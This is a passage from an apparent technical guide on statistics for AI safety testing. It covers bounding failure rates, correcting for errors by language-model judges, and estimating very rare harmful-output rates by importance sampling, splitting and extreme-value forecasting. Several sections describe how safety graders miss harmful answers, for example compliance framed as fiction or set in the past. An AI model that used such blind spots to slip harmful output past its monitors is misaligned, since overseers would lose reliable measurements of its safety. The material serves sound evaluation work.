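The last row is the Fréchet bound, the only row that a developer could defend from the separate tests alone. The other rows show how much each assumption changes the result. A reader with reason to believe that the safeguards fail for unrelated causes might accept 0.13%, but one who knows that both rely on the same underlying model probably shouldn't. The example also treats the 1% rate as known. If upper bounds replace it, the last row becomes the smaller of the two bounds, and the other rows are only as reliable as the bounds used to calculate them.

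Where possible, it is better to run both safeguards on the same attacks and count how often both fail. If that never happens in 500 independent attacks, the usual 0.60% bound applies to the joint failure rate. It would take about 2,300 attacks without a joint failure to lower the bound to 0.13%, the value the Gaussian copula gives for a latent correlation of 0.5.

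## Errors made by the grader

A test with no recorded failures shows only that the grader found none. In a large test, the grader is usually a language model, often called a judge, because people don't have time to read every response. A judge can miss a harmful answer written as fiction, and it can flag a refusal that repeats dangerous words from the request. Missed failures make the usual upper bound on the failure rate too low, while false alarms make a safe model look unsafe.

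### Sensitivity, specificity and the flagged rate

A grader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true failures that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of true passes that it leaves unflagged. The grader flags a trial either because the trial failed and the grader caught it, with probability p × Se, or because the trial passed and the grader raised a false alarm, with probability (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The flagged rate f is the sum:

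f = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges:

p = (f − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags passes at the same rate as failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the flagged rate.

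If all 500 responses in the running example are true passes and the grader's specificity is 99%, the grader will flag about five of them, and the chance that it flags none is only 0.7%. False flags therefore limit how low a measured failure rate can go. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), they were concentrated on certain prompts and made up about 1.4% of responses to the hardest ones.

If the grader flags nothing, the safest assumption is that it never raises false alarms, because assuming a lower specificity would reduce the upper bound on the failure rate p. The flagged rate is then p × Se, where Se is the grader's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% upper bound after 500 tests solves (1 − 0.8p)^500 = 0.05, which gives 0.75%, compared with 0.60% for a grader that catches every failure.

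| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 500 unflagged responses | Unflagged responses needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60% | 299 |
| 80% | 0.75% | 373 |
| 50% | 1.19% | 598 |
| 20% | 2.99% | 1,497 |
| 5% | 11.9% | 5,990 |

False alarms increase the number of trials a test needs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to convert a target failure rate into a target flagged rate. With a target failure rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the target flagged rate is 1.79%. A model that never fails is still flagged in 1% of trials, so it needs about 1,500 trials for an 80% chance of showing that it meets the target. Without false alarms, 373 trials would always be enough for this model to show that.

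### When the corrected rate is negative

Suppose the grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags three of the 500 responses. The flagged rate is 0.6%, less than the 1% expected from false alarms alone, so the corrected failure rate is −0.5%. Negative estimates like this one come from ordinary sampling error and occur about 44% of the time if the model never fails.

A poor estimate of specificity can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four rates using a specificity estimated from only three labels, and three of the corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. This is reasonable for a single best guess, but a tester still has to report how high the rate could be.

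For three flags in 500, the exact upper bound on the flagged rate is 1.54%. Putting this into the correction gives an upper bound of 0.69% on the failure rate. A tester who isn't sure about the 99% specificity can assume there were no false alarms, which raises the bound to 1.9%.

If the grader flags nothing, even the corrected upper bound is negative, at −0.5%. This result contradicts the assumed specificity, so the tester should go back to the 0.75% bound.

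### Uncertainty about sensitivity

These bounds assume the grader's error rates are known, but testers have to estimate them. Suppose the grader caught 18 of 20 known failures. The observed sensitivity is 90%, which would give a bound of 0.66% after a clean run. To allow for the small sample, the tester can split the permitted 5% error equally between the flagged rate and the sensitivity. This gives an exact 97.5% upper bound of 0.74% on the flagged rate and an exact 97.5% lower bound of 68.3% on the sensitivity. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 1.08% on the failure rate.

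By Bonferroni's argument, this bound has at most a 5% chance of error. If the grader had caught all 20 failures instead of 18, the bound would be 0.88%. A Bayesian analysis of the actual result, with uniform priors on the failure rate and the sensitivity, gives a bound of about 0.70%. The Bayesian bound is lower because the failure rate and the sensitivity are unlikely to both be at the unfavourable ends of their ranges, but it doesn't guarantee at most a 5% chance of error.

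Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval for the general case. Its width comes from an approximate variance, where m1 and m0 are the numbers of failures and passes that people labelled to check the grader:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + p² Se(1 − Se)/m1] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The formula multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by p², the square of the estimated failure rate, so this uncertainty almost disappears when the estimate is close to zero. The formula is therefore of little use for working out how many failures a weak grader could have missed in a clean run. Lee and colleagues also use the formula to decide which labels to collect. With a flagged rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, their rule gives about 22 labelled passes per labelled failure, although a tester with a clean run mostly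 needs labelled failures.

In the simulations, coverage stayed close to 95% for true accuracies from 0% to 100%. But the simulated judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, so on average it marked between 30% and 90% of answers as correct. The simulations therefore did not test a grader that flags almost nothing.

Resampling the grader's results can also hide uncertainty. The study of AI reviewers redraws the sensitivity from a binomial distribution based on 61 correct decisions out of 70. If the grader had been right every time, each redraw would also give 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by using Jeffreys priors. In its example, correcting for bias from the grader's errors reduced the difference between two conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. That interval is too wide to tell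 which condition had the higher rate.

### How accurate current safety graders are

Recent checks of safety graders have found error rates far above 1%. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, acknowledges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that its evaluator's error rate is still above target. It withholds each model's results for individual hazards, partly because any margin of error it could report would not account for the evaluator's mistakes. Those mistakes can matter more than sampling error. For example, if a grader missed 15% of harmful responses and flagged 40% of safe ones, it would flag about 200 of 500 safe responses. Correcting the flagged rate would mean subtracting 0.40 and dividing by 0.45 (1 − 0.15 − 0.40), which would more than double the sampling error.

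Published error rates can use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge on 270 responses and reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is the 26 violations the judge missed divided by all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply about 194 true violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The false positive rate, reported as 3.7%, is also about 13% when divided by the number of safe responses.

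Small graders can be much worse. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters on responses to jailbreaks. These graders found no compliance in one collection where larger graders and people found a substantial amount. One small grader could agree with a frontier model on nearly 80% of responses and still under-report successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold. If it raised no false alarms, its sensitivity was below 5%, and a failure rate of 12% would still be possible after 500 unflagged responses.

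High agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a grader is accurate when most responses belong to one class. If 0.5% of responses are failures, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 99.5% of the time. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared Llama Guard, a safety classifier, with human labels on the answers of several models. The two agreed on 79% of answers from Qwen3-8B, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.12. Random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 76% of the time. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 93% and kappa was 0.83. Part of this gap may come from different shares of harmful answers, but a tester shouldn't assume that a grader checked on one model works equally well on another.

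### Planted failures

To show with 95% confidence that a grader's sensitivity is at least 80%, a tester needs 14 known failures, and the grader must catch all of them. If the model fails 0.5% of the time, people would have to read about 2,800 responses to find 14 failures. The tester can get failures more easily from an older model, or write them by hand, and mix them with ordinary responses.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the labelled set has a different share of failures from the test, so half of the planted set can be failures. But the grader must flag planted failures with the same probability as real ones, and planted failures may be easier to spot. *The Missing Compliance Class* found that requests framed as fiction or set in the past led small judges to label compliant answers as evasive. A well-trained model may have few failures left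 except disguised ones like these. If a grader catches 90% of blatant failures but only 50% of disguised ones, the upper bound on the failure rate after 500 unflagged responses is 0.66% if all failures are blatant and 1.19% if all are disguised.

It helps to plant failures that use the same disguises as the test's prompts and to report the grader's sensitivity separately for each disguise. This still doesn't measure its sensitivity to kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

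### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) takes another approach. People label a random sample of the test's own responses, and the tester uses the differences between their labels and the grader's to correct the overall flagged rate:

corrected rate = flagged rate in the whole test + (human failure rate − flagged rate) in the labelled sample

Suppose the grader flags 5% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 400 of them, it flags 4.5% and people find failures in 3%. The grader's rate in the sample is 1.5 percentage points higher than the human rate, so the corrected rate for all the responses is 5% − 1.5%, or 3.5%. A later version of this method, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its labels correlate poorly with the human ones.

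When a test finds no failures, the method can have the same problem as the Wald interval. If people label 100 of the 500 unflagged responses and find no failures, every difference between the human and grader labels is zero, and the basic normal interval runs from 0% to 0%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, acknowledges that the method treats complete agreement as proof of a perfect grader, and suggests adding two imaginary labelled responses, one missed failure and one false alarm. For these 100 labels, the normal interval then extends to 2.7%. The exact two-sided interval from the human labels alone extends to 3.6%, so the adjustment helps but is still too optimistic.

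Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a Python package for small evaluations, and tests it in simulations. For binary tests of up to 100 items, with pass rates from 2% to 98%, Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst setting. Bootstrap intervals contained it 82.5% of the time on average and 16.6% in the worst setting.

Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that had no true difference, using real scores from model graders and a different grader for each group. Uncorrected scores produced a false finding 57% to 97% of the time on average, depending on the statistical test. Prediction-powered corrections reduced this to between 4% and 6%, close to the intended 5%. Using different graders is a deliberately hard case, but uncorrected scores were also misleading in a demonstration that used the same six graders throughout. Their average scores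 for 860 student texts agreed well with human scores (a weighted kappa of 0.66), yet differed highly significantly between essay topics (p = 0.0002). The human scores for all the texts showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected analysis (p = 0.31).

The package requires at least 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. Both numbers are far too small when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 30 responses contains no failures 86% of the time. The main binary simulations of the correction used a rate of about 50%, so they don't cover rare failures. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines machine predictions with adaptively chosen labels, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events.

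The grader also helps the method less when failures are rare. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between human and grader labels, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a squared correlation of 0.65 when half the responses are failures, but only 0.23 when 0.5% are failures.

### Reviewing all flags and a sample of passes

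When failures are rare, nearly all the responses in a random sample that people label will be passes. It is better for people to review every flagged response and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Reviewing the flagged responses removes the false alarms. Suppose the grader has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and flags five of the 500 responses. The corrected upper bound is 1.4%. If people read the five responses and find that all are passes, the bound falls to 0.75%.

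Reviewers need to sample the cases the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with transaction agents, but human review confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for that batch is zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. The paper puts the judge's sensitivity at about 20%, but if the judge had independently had a 20% chance of catching each defect, it would have missed all 23 only 0.6% of the time. The 20% was a poor guide to this batch because it describes kinds of defect, not single turns of conversation.

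Suppose people review 100 of the unflagged responses in the running example and find no failures. Without any assumption about the grader, the upper bound is about 3.0%, the same as for 100 trials labelled by people. The other unflagged responses can tighten the bound only if the tester has separate evidence of the grader's sensitivity, such as its having caught 18 of 20 planted failures.

If the sample contains missed failures, the tester has to scale them up. Suppose a grader flags 60 of 5,000 responses and people confirm 20 of the flags. They also read 500 of the 4,940 unflagged responses and find one failure. People read all the flags but only about a tenth of the rest, so the one missed failure represents about ten. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 20 out of 30, or 67%, rather than 20 out of 21. This estimate is rough, because an exact 95% interval for the total number of missed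 failures runs from 1 to about 55, which puts the sensitivity anywhere from 27% to 95%.

Reviewers should see the flagged and unflagged responses mixed together, without the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which could bias human labels towards that verdict. In this setting, such bias would lead reviewers to overlook the same failures as the grader, making the grader's sensitivity look too high.

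## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

If a model passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million responses would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still produce a thousand failures a day. With a test of feasible size, a developer can establish lower rates only by recording more than a pass or failure in each trial, or by making assumptions about failures that didn't occur in the test.

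### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model that fails often, called the proposal, and then corrects for the alteration. Write P(x) for the probability that the model under test gives response x to a prompt, Q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and h(x) for an indicator that is 1 if x is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

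The second sum is an average over responses from the proposal. With k such responses, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ [P(x_i)/Q(x_i)] h(x_i)

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the response's weight. A developer who can see the probability of every token can calculate it exactly.

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of its responses to a prompt, the proposal fails on 20%, and every failing response is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the model. Each failure has a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 responses from the proposal would fail, giving an estimate of (100/2,000)/500, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be as precise, and 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

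In practice, the gains are smaller because the importance weights vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the proposal distribution by shifting the model's internal activations. They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 ordinary responses to each request as a reference. Importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

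The comparison left out requests with no failures among the 10,000 reference responses, so it mostly covers rates of about 1 in 10,000 and above. For one request, Angell and colleagues report a rate of 5 in a trillion, which no direct test could confirm. The worst of 25 rewordings of that request had an estimated rate of 0.15%, so a tiny rate for one prompt is poor evidence about similar prompts.

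### Missed failures and dominant weights

Importance sampling is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that the model can, but an unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the model in the example has a second kind of failure, which makes up another 0.01% of its responses but only one in a million of the proposal's. The true failure rate is then 0.02%. In 1,999 out of 2,000 tests, none of the 500 responses from the proposal is a failure of the new kind, and the estimate stays near 0.01%. The usual 95% interval, about 0.008% to 0.012%, excludes the true rate. In the remaining test, a single response with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 20%, a thousand times the true rate.

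*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses an effective sample size to monitor the weights. A standard formula is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a weight. A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one weight were a thousand times larger than the others, the effective sample size would be about 1.2. The effective sample size can reveal a dominant weight only after that weight has appeared, so it would look perfect in the 1,999 tests that missed the second kind of failure.

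Angell and colleagues reduce the variation in two ways. They can use the altered model for only the first few tokens. Later tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so they don't affect the weight. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at every token, so the proposal can produce anything the original model can. With equal shares, however, the weight can still double at each token, so its upper limit after 100 tokens is 2^100.

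If the proposal produces no failures, the estimate and its standard error are both zero. A developer could still get a valid bound by tossing a coin before each response to choose between the model being tested and the proposal, which keeps every weight at or below 2. After 500 responses without a failure, the upper bound would be 1.2%, twice the bound from 500 ordinary responses. Importance sampling therefore helps when the proposal produces failures, but gives a weaker bound than ordinary sampling when it produces none.

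Grader errors also become more serious. In the original example, the average passing response has a weight of 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for a failure. If the grader wrongly flagged one such pass as a failure among the 500 responses, the estimate would rise by 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true failure rate. People should therefore check the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

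### Early tests on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem with transformers of one, two and four layers. They drew inputs of random tokens from eight distributions and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top output. The models were deterministic, so only the inputs were random. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, according to a reference run of 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs of the model.

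Two of the four methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the target token. One changed each input token's probability separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs. The remaining two methods extrapolated from the model's internal values. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) split each internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part to turn 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other method, the simplest of the four, fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

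The table gives the average loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
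| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but the scoring helped it. Their loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't do this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling searches often found no suitable input, and their estimates fell to zero.

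Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting instead, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score s that measures how close a sample is to failure, and levels L1 to LK that lead up to the failure threshold:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2 given s ≥ L1) × ... × P(s ≥ LK given s ≥ L(K−1))

A probability of one in a million could be split into six steps, where the probability of passing each step is 10%. At each step, the method discards the samples below that step's level, copies the others and varies the copies at random without letting them fall back below it. With 1,000 independent samples per step, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million samples for the same precision. In practice the copies are related, so the error is larger.

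Their version varies the model's internal states, which it assumes follow a Student t distribution. It was more accurate than QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, QLD did better because it tends to estimate too high. This tendency comes from treating uncorrelated parts as independent, and a safety test can't rely on it to hold in another model.

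Methods that search for failures can also fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Rare events in larger models

Yang and colleagues train the proposal by adjusting the model's own parameters, and don't need examples of the rare event to start. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, and checked the estimates against separate reference values. In the easiest setting to verify, which concerned the presence of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, with the computation for training included.

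With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. An estimate with that much error is still informative for a probability of 10⁻⁸, since 128 ordinary passes would give an upper bound of 2.3%. But a program can check without error whether a token is present, which it cannot do for harmful behaviour.

Other recent methods avoid training a proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses a score to guide a random walk through whole responses, though Yang and colleagues report that it found no events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and moves the budget towards partial responses that look likely to end in failure. Many application developers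 can't see a model's internal values. For them, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a splitting-type method that searches through prompts while keeping track of their probability under a stated distribution. The paper covers ten open-weight models and, for excessively long answers only, two frontier models.

### Forecasting from the highest-risk prompts

A prompt that fails once in 1,000 responses and one that fails once in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single trial. Measuring each prompt's failure probability distinguishes them. If the failure is one specified output, a developer can calculate its probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for each of its tokens, without sampling any responses. But a harmful answer can have many wordings. If 1,000 wordings each have a probability of 10⁻⁸, measuring only one misses nearly all of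 the 10⁻⁵ total.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger deployment:

1. Draw m prompts from the distribution expected in deployment, and measure each prompt's failure probability p_i.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ_i = −ln(−ln p_i), which rises with p_i.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share S of prompts that score at least as high.
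4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S is nearly linear at high scores.

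On such a line, −ln p falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this example, a developer has measured 1,000 prompts and the factor is 1.5:

| Rank of the prompt | Its failure probability |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.22% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in a million (forecast) | 6.5% |

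The line gives a forecast failure rate of 6.5% for the worst prompt in a deployment of a million. It also implies that about one prompt in 2.6 million fails more than 10% of the time. The average failure rate along the line is 1.3 in a million, so if the model answers each of the million prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is about 74%. A pass/fail test of the original 1,000 prompts would have had no failures 99.9% of the time.

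### Reported accuracy

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 outputs containing dangerous information, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

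The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Overall, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those made with the normal distribution.

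A smaller experiment measured failure probabilities by sampling responses and looking for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher, which limits how large errors on this scale can be. In another experiment, the prompts were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and a failure was a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest failure probability among the system prompts had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that made the misaligned answer the more likely one were much less accurate, with an average error of 1.05 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 11.

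### Whether the tail continues

The forecast depends on prompts riskier than any in the sample. In the example with 1,000 prompts, about nine tenths of the forecast average failure rate comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000. The table shows how it changes if the pattern beyond the sample is different:

| Beyond the top 1 in 1,000 | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Failure probabilities stay at 0.01% | 0.2 in a million |
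| The line continues | 1.3 in a million |
| The line continues, but one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a group that fails half the time | 11 in a million |

A sample of 1,000 prompts would contain none of the special group 98% of the time, so the developer could not tell these cases apart. Such a group could plausibly consist of prompts in a language that safety training neglected, much like the questions that all 67 of Chen's models got wrong. Extreme-value theory doesn't rule out such groups, because it describes what happens as samples become very large and can't establish that 1,000 prompts are enough.

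Even if the line is right, with only ten points the standard error of its slope is at least about a third of the slope. If −ln p, on a logarithmic scale, fell a third faster or slower with each tenfold increase, the forecast for the top prompt in a million would be 16% or 1.7% instead of 6.5%. Jones and colleagues don't provide uncertainty estimates for their forecasts.

The ten highest scores also need to come from different sources. If each of the 500 prompts in the running example had a measured probability, the ten highest could all come from one of the 20 templates. The line would then reflect variation within that template and give little information about new templates.

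### Checking an estimate

A developer can test a forecast on data already collected. With 10,000 measured prompts, they can fit the line to a random 1,000 and compare its forecast with the highest probabilities among the other 9,000. If the prompts are clustered by template, the developer should hold out whole templates. This tests the extrapolation over one factor of ten, but a sample of 10,000 prompts would still contain no prompts from the special group 82% of the time.

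Angell and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using importance sampling to estimate the probabilities. Results for 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. However, the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. A random split would also put rewordings of the same request in both sets, so the result is better evidence about new wordings than about new requests.

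Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations, and that they didn't study changes in the kinds of prompts users send. They suggest that forecasts could extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked them at that scale.

A developer can check importance sampling by first using it to estimate the rate of a milder failure, one that happens about once in 1,000 responses, and comparing the result with direct sampling. They can also compare estimates from proposals built in different ways. If the estimates disagree by more than their standard errors, at least one proposal is probably missing some failures. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all the proposals may miss the same failures.

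Deployment eventually provides a direct test. If the forecast average is 1.3 failures per million responses, ten confirmed failures in the first million would show that it was too low. Seeing no failures would prove little, since this would happen 26% of the time even if the forecast were exactly right. The grader also needs a very low false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 safe responses in that million, and people would have to review them all to find one or two real failures.
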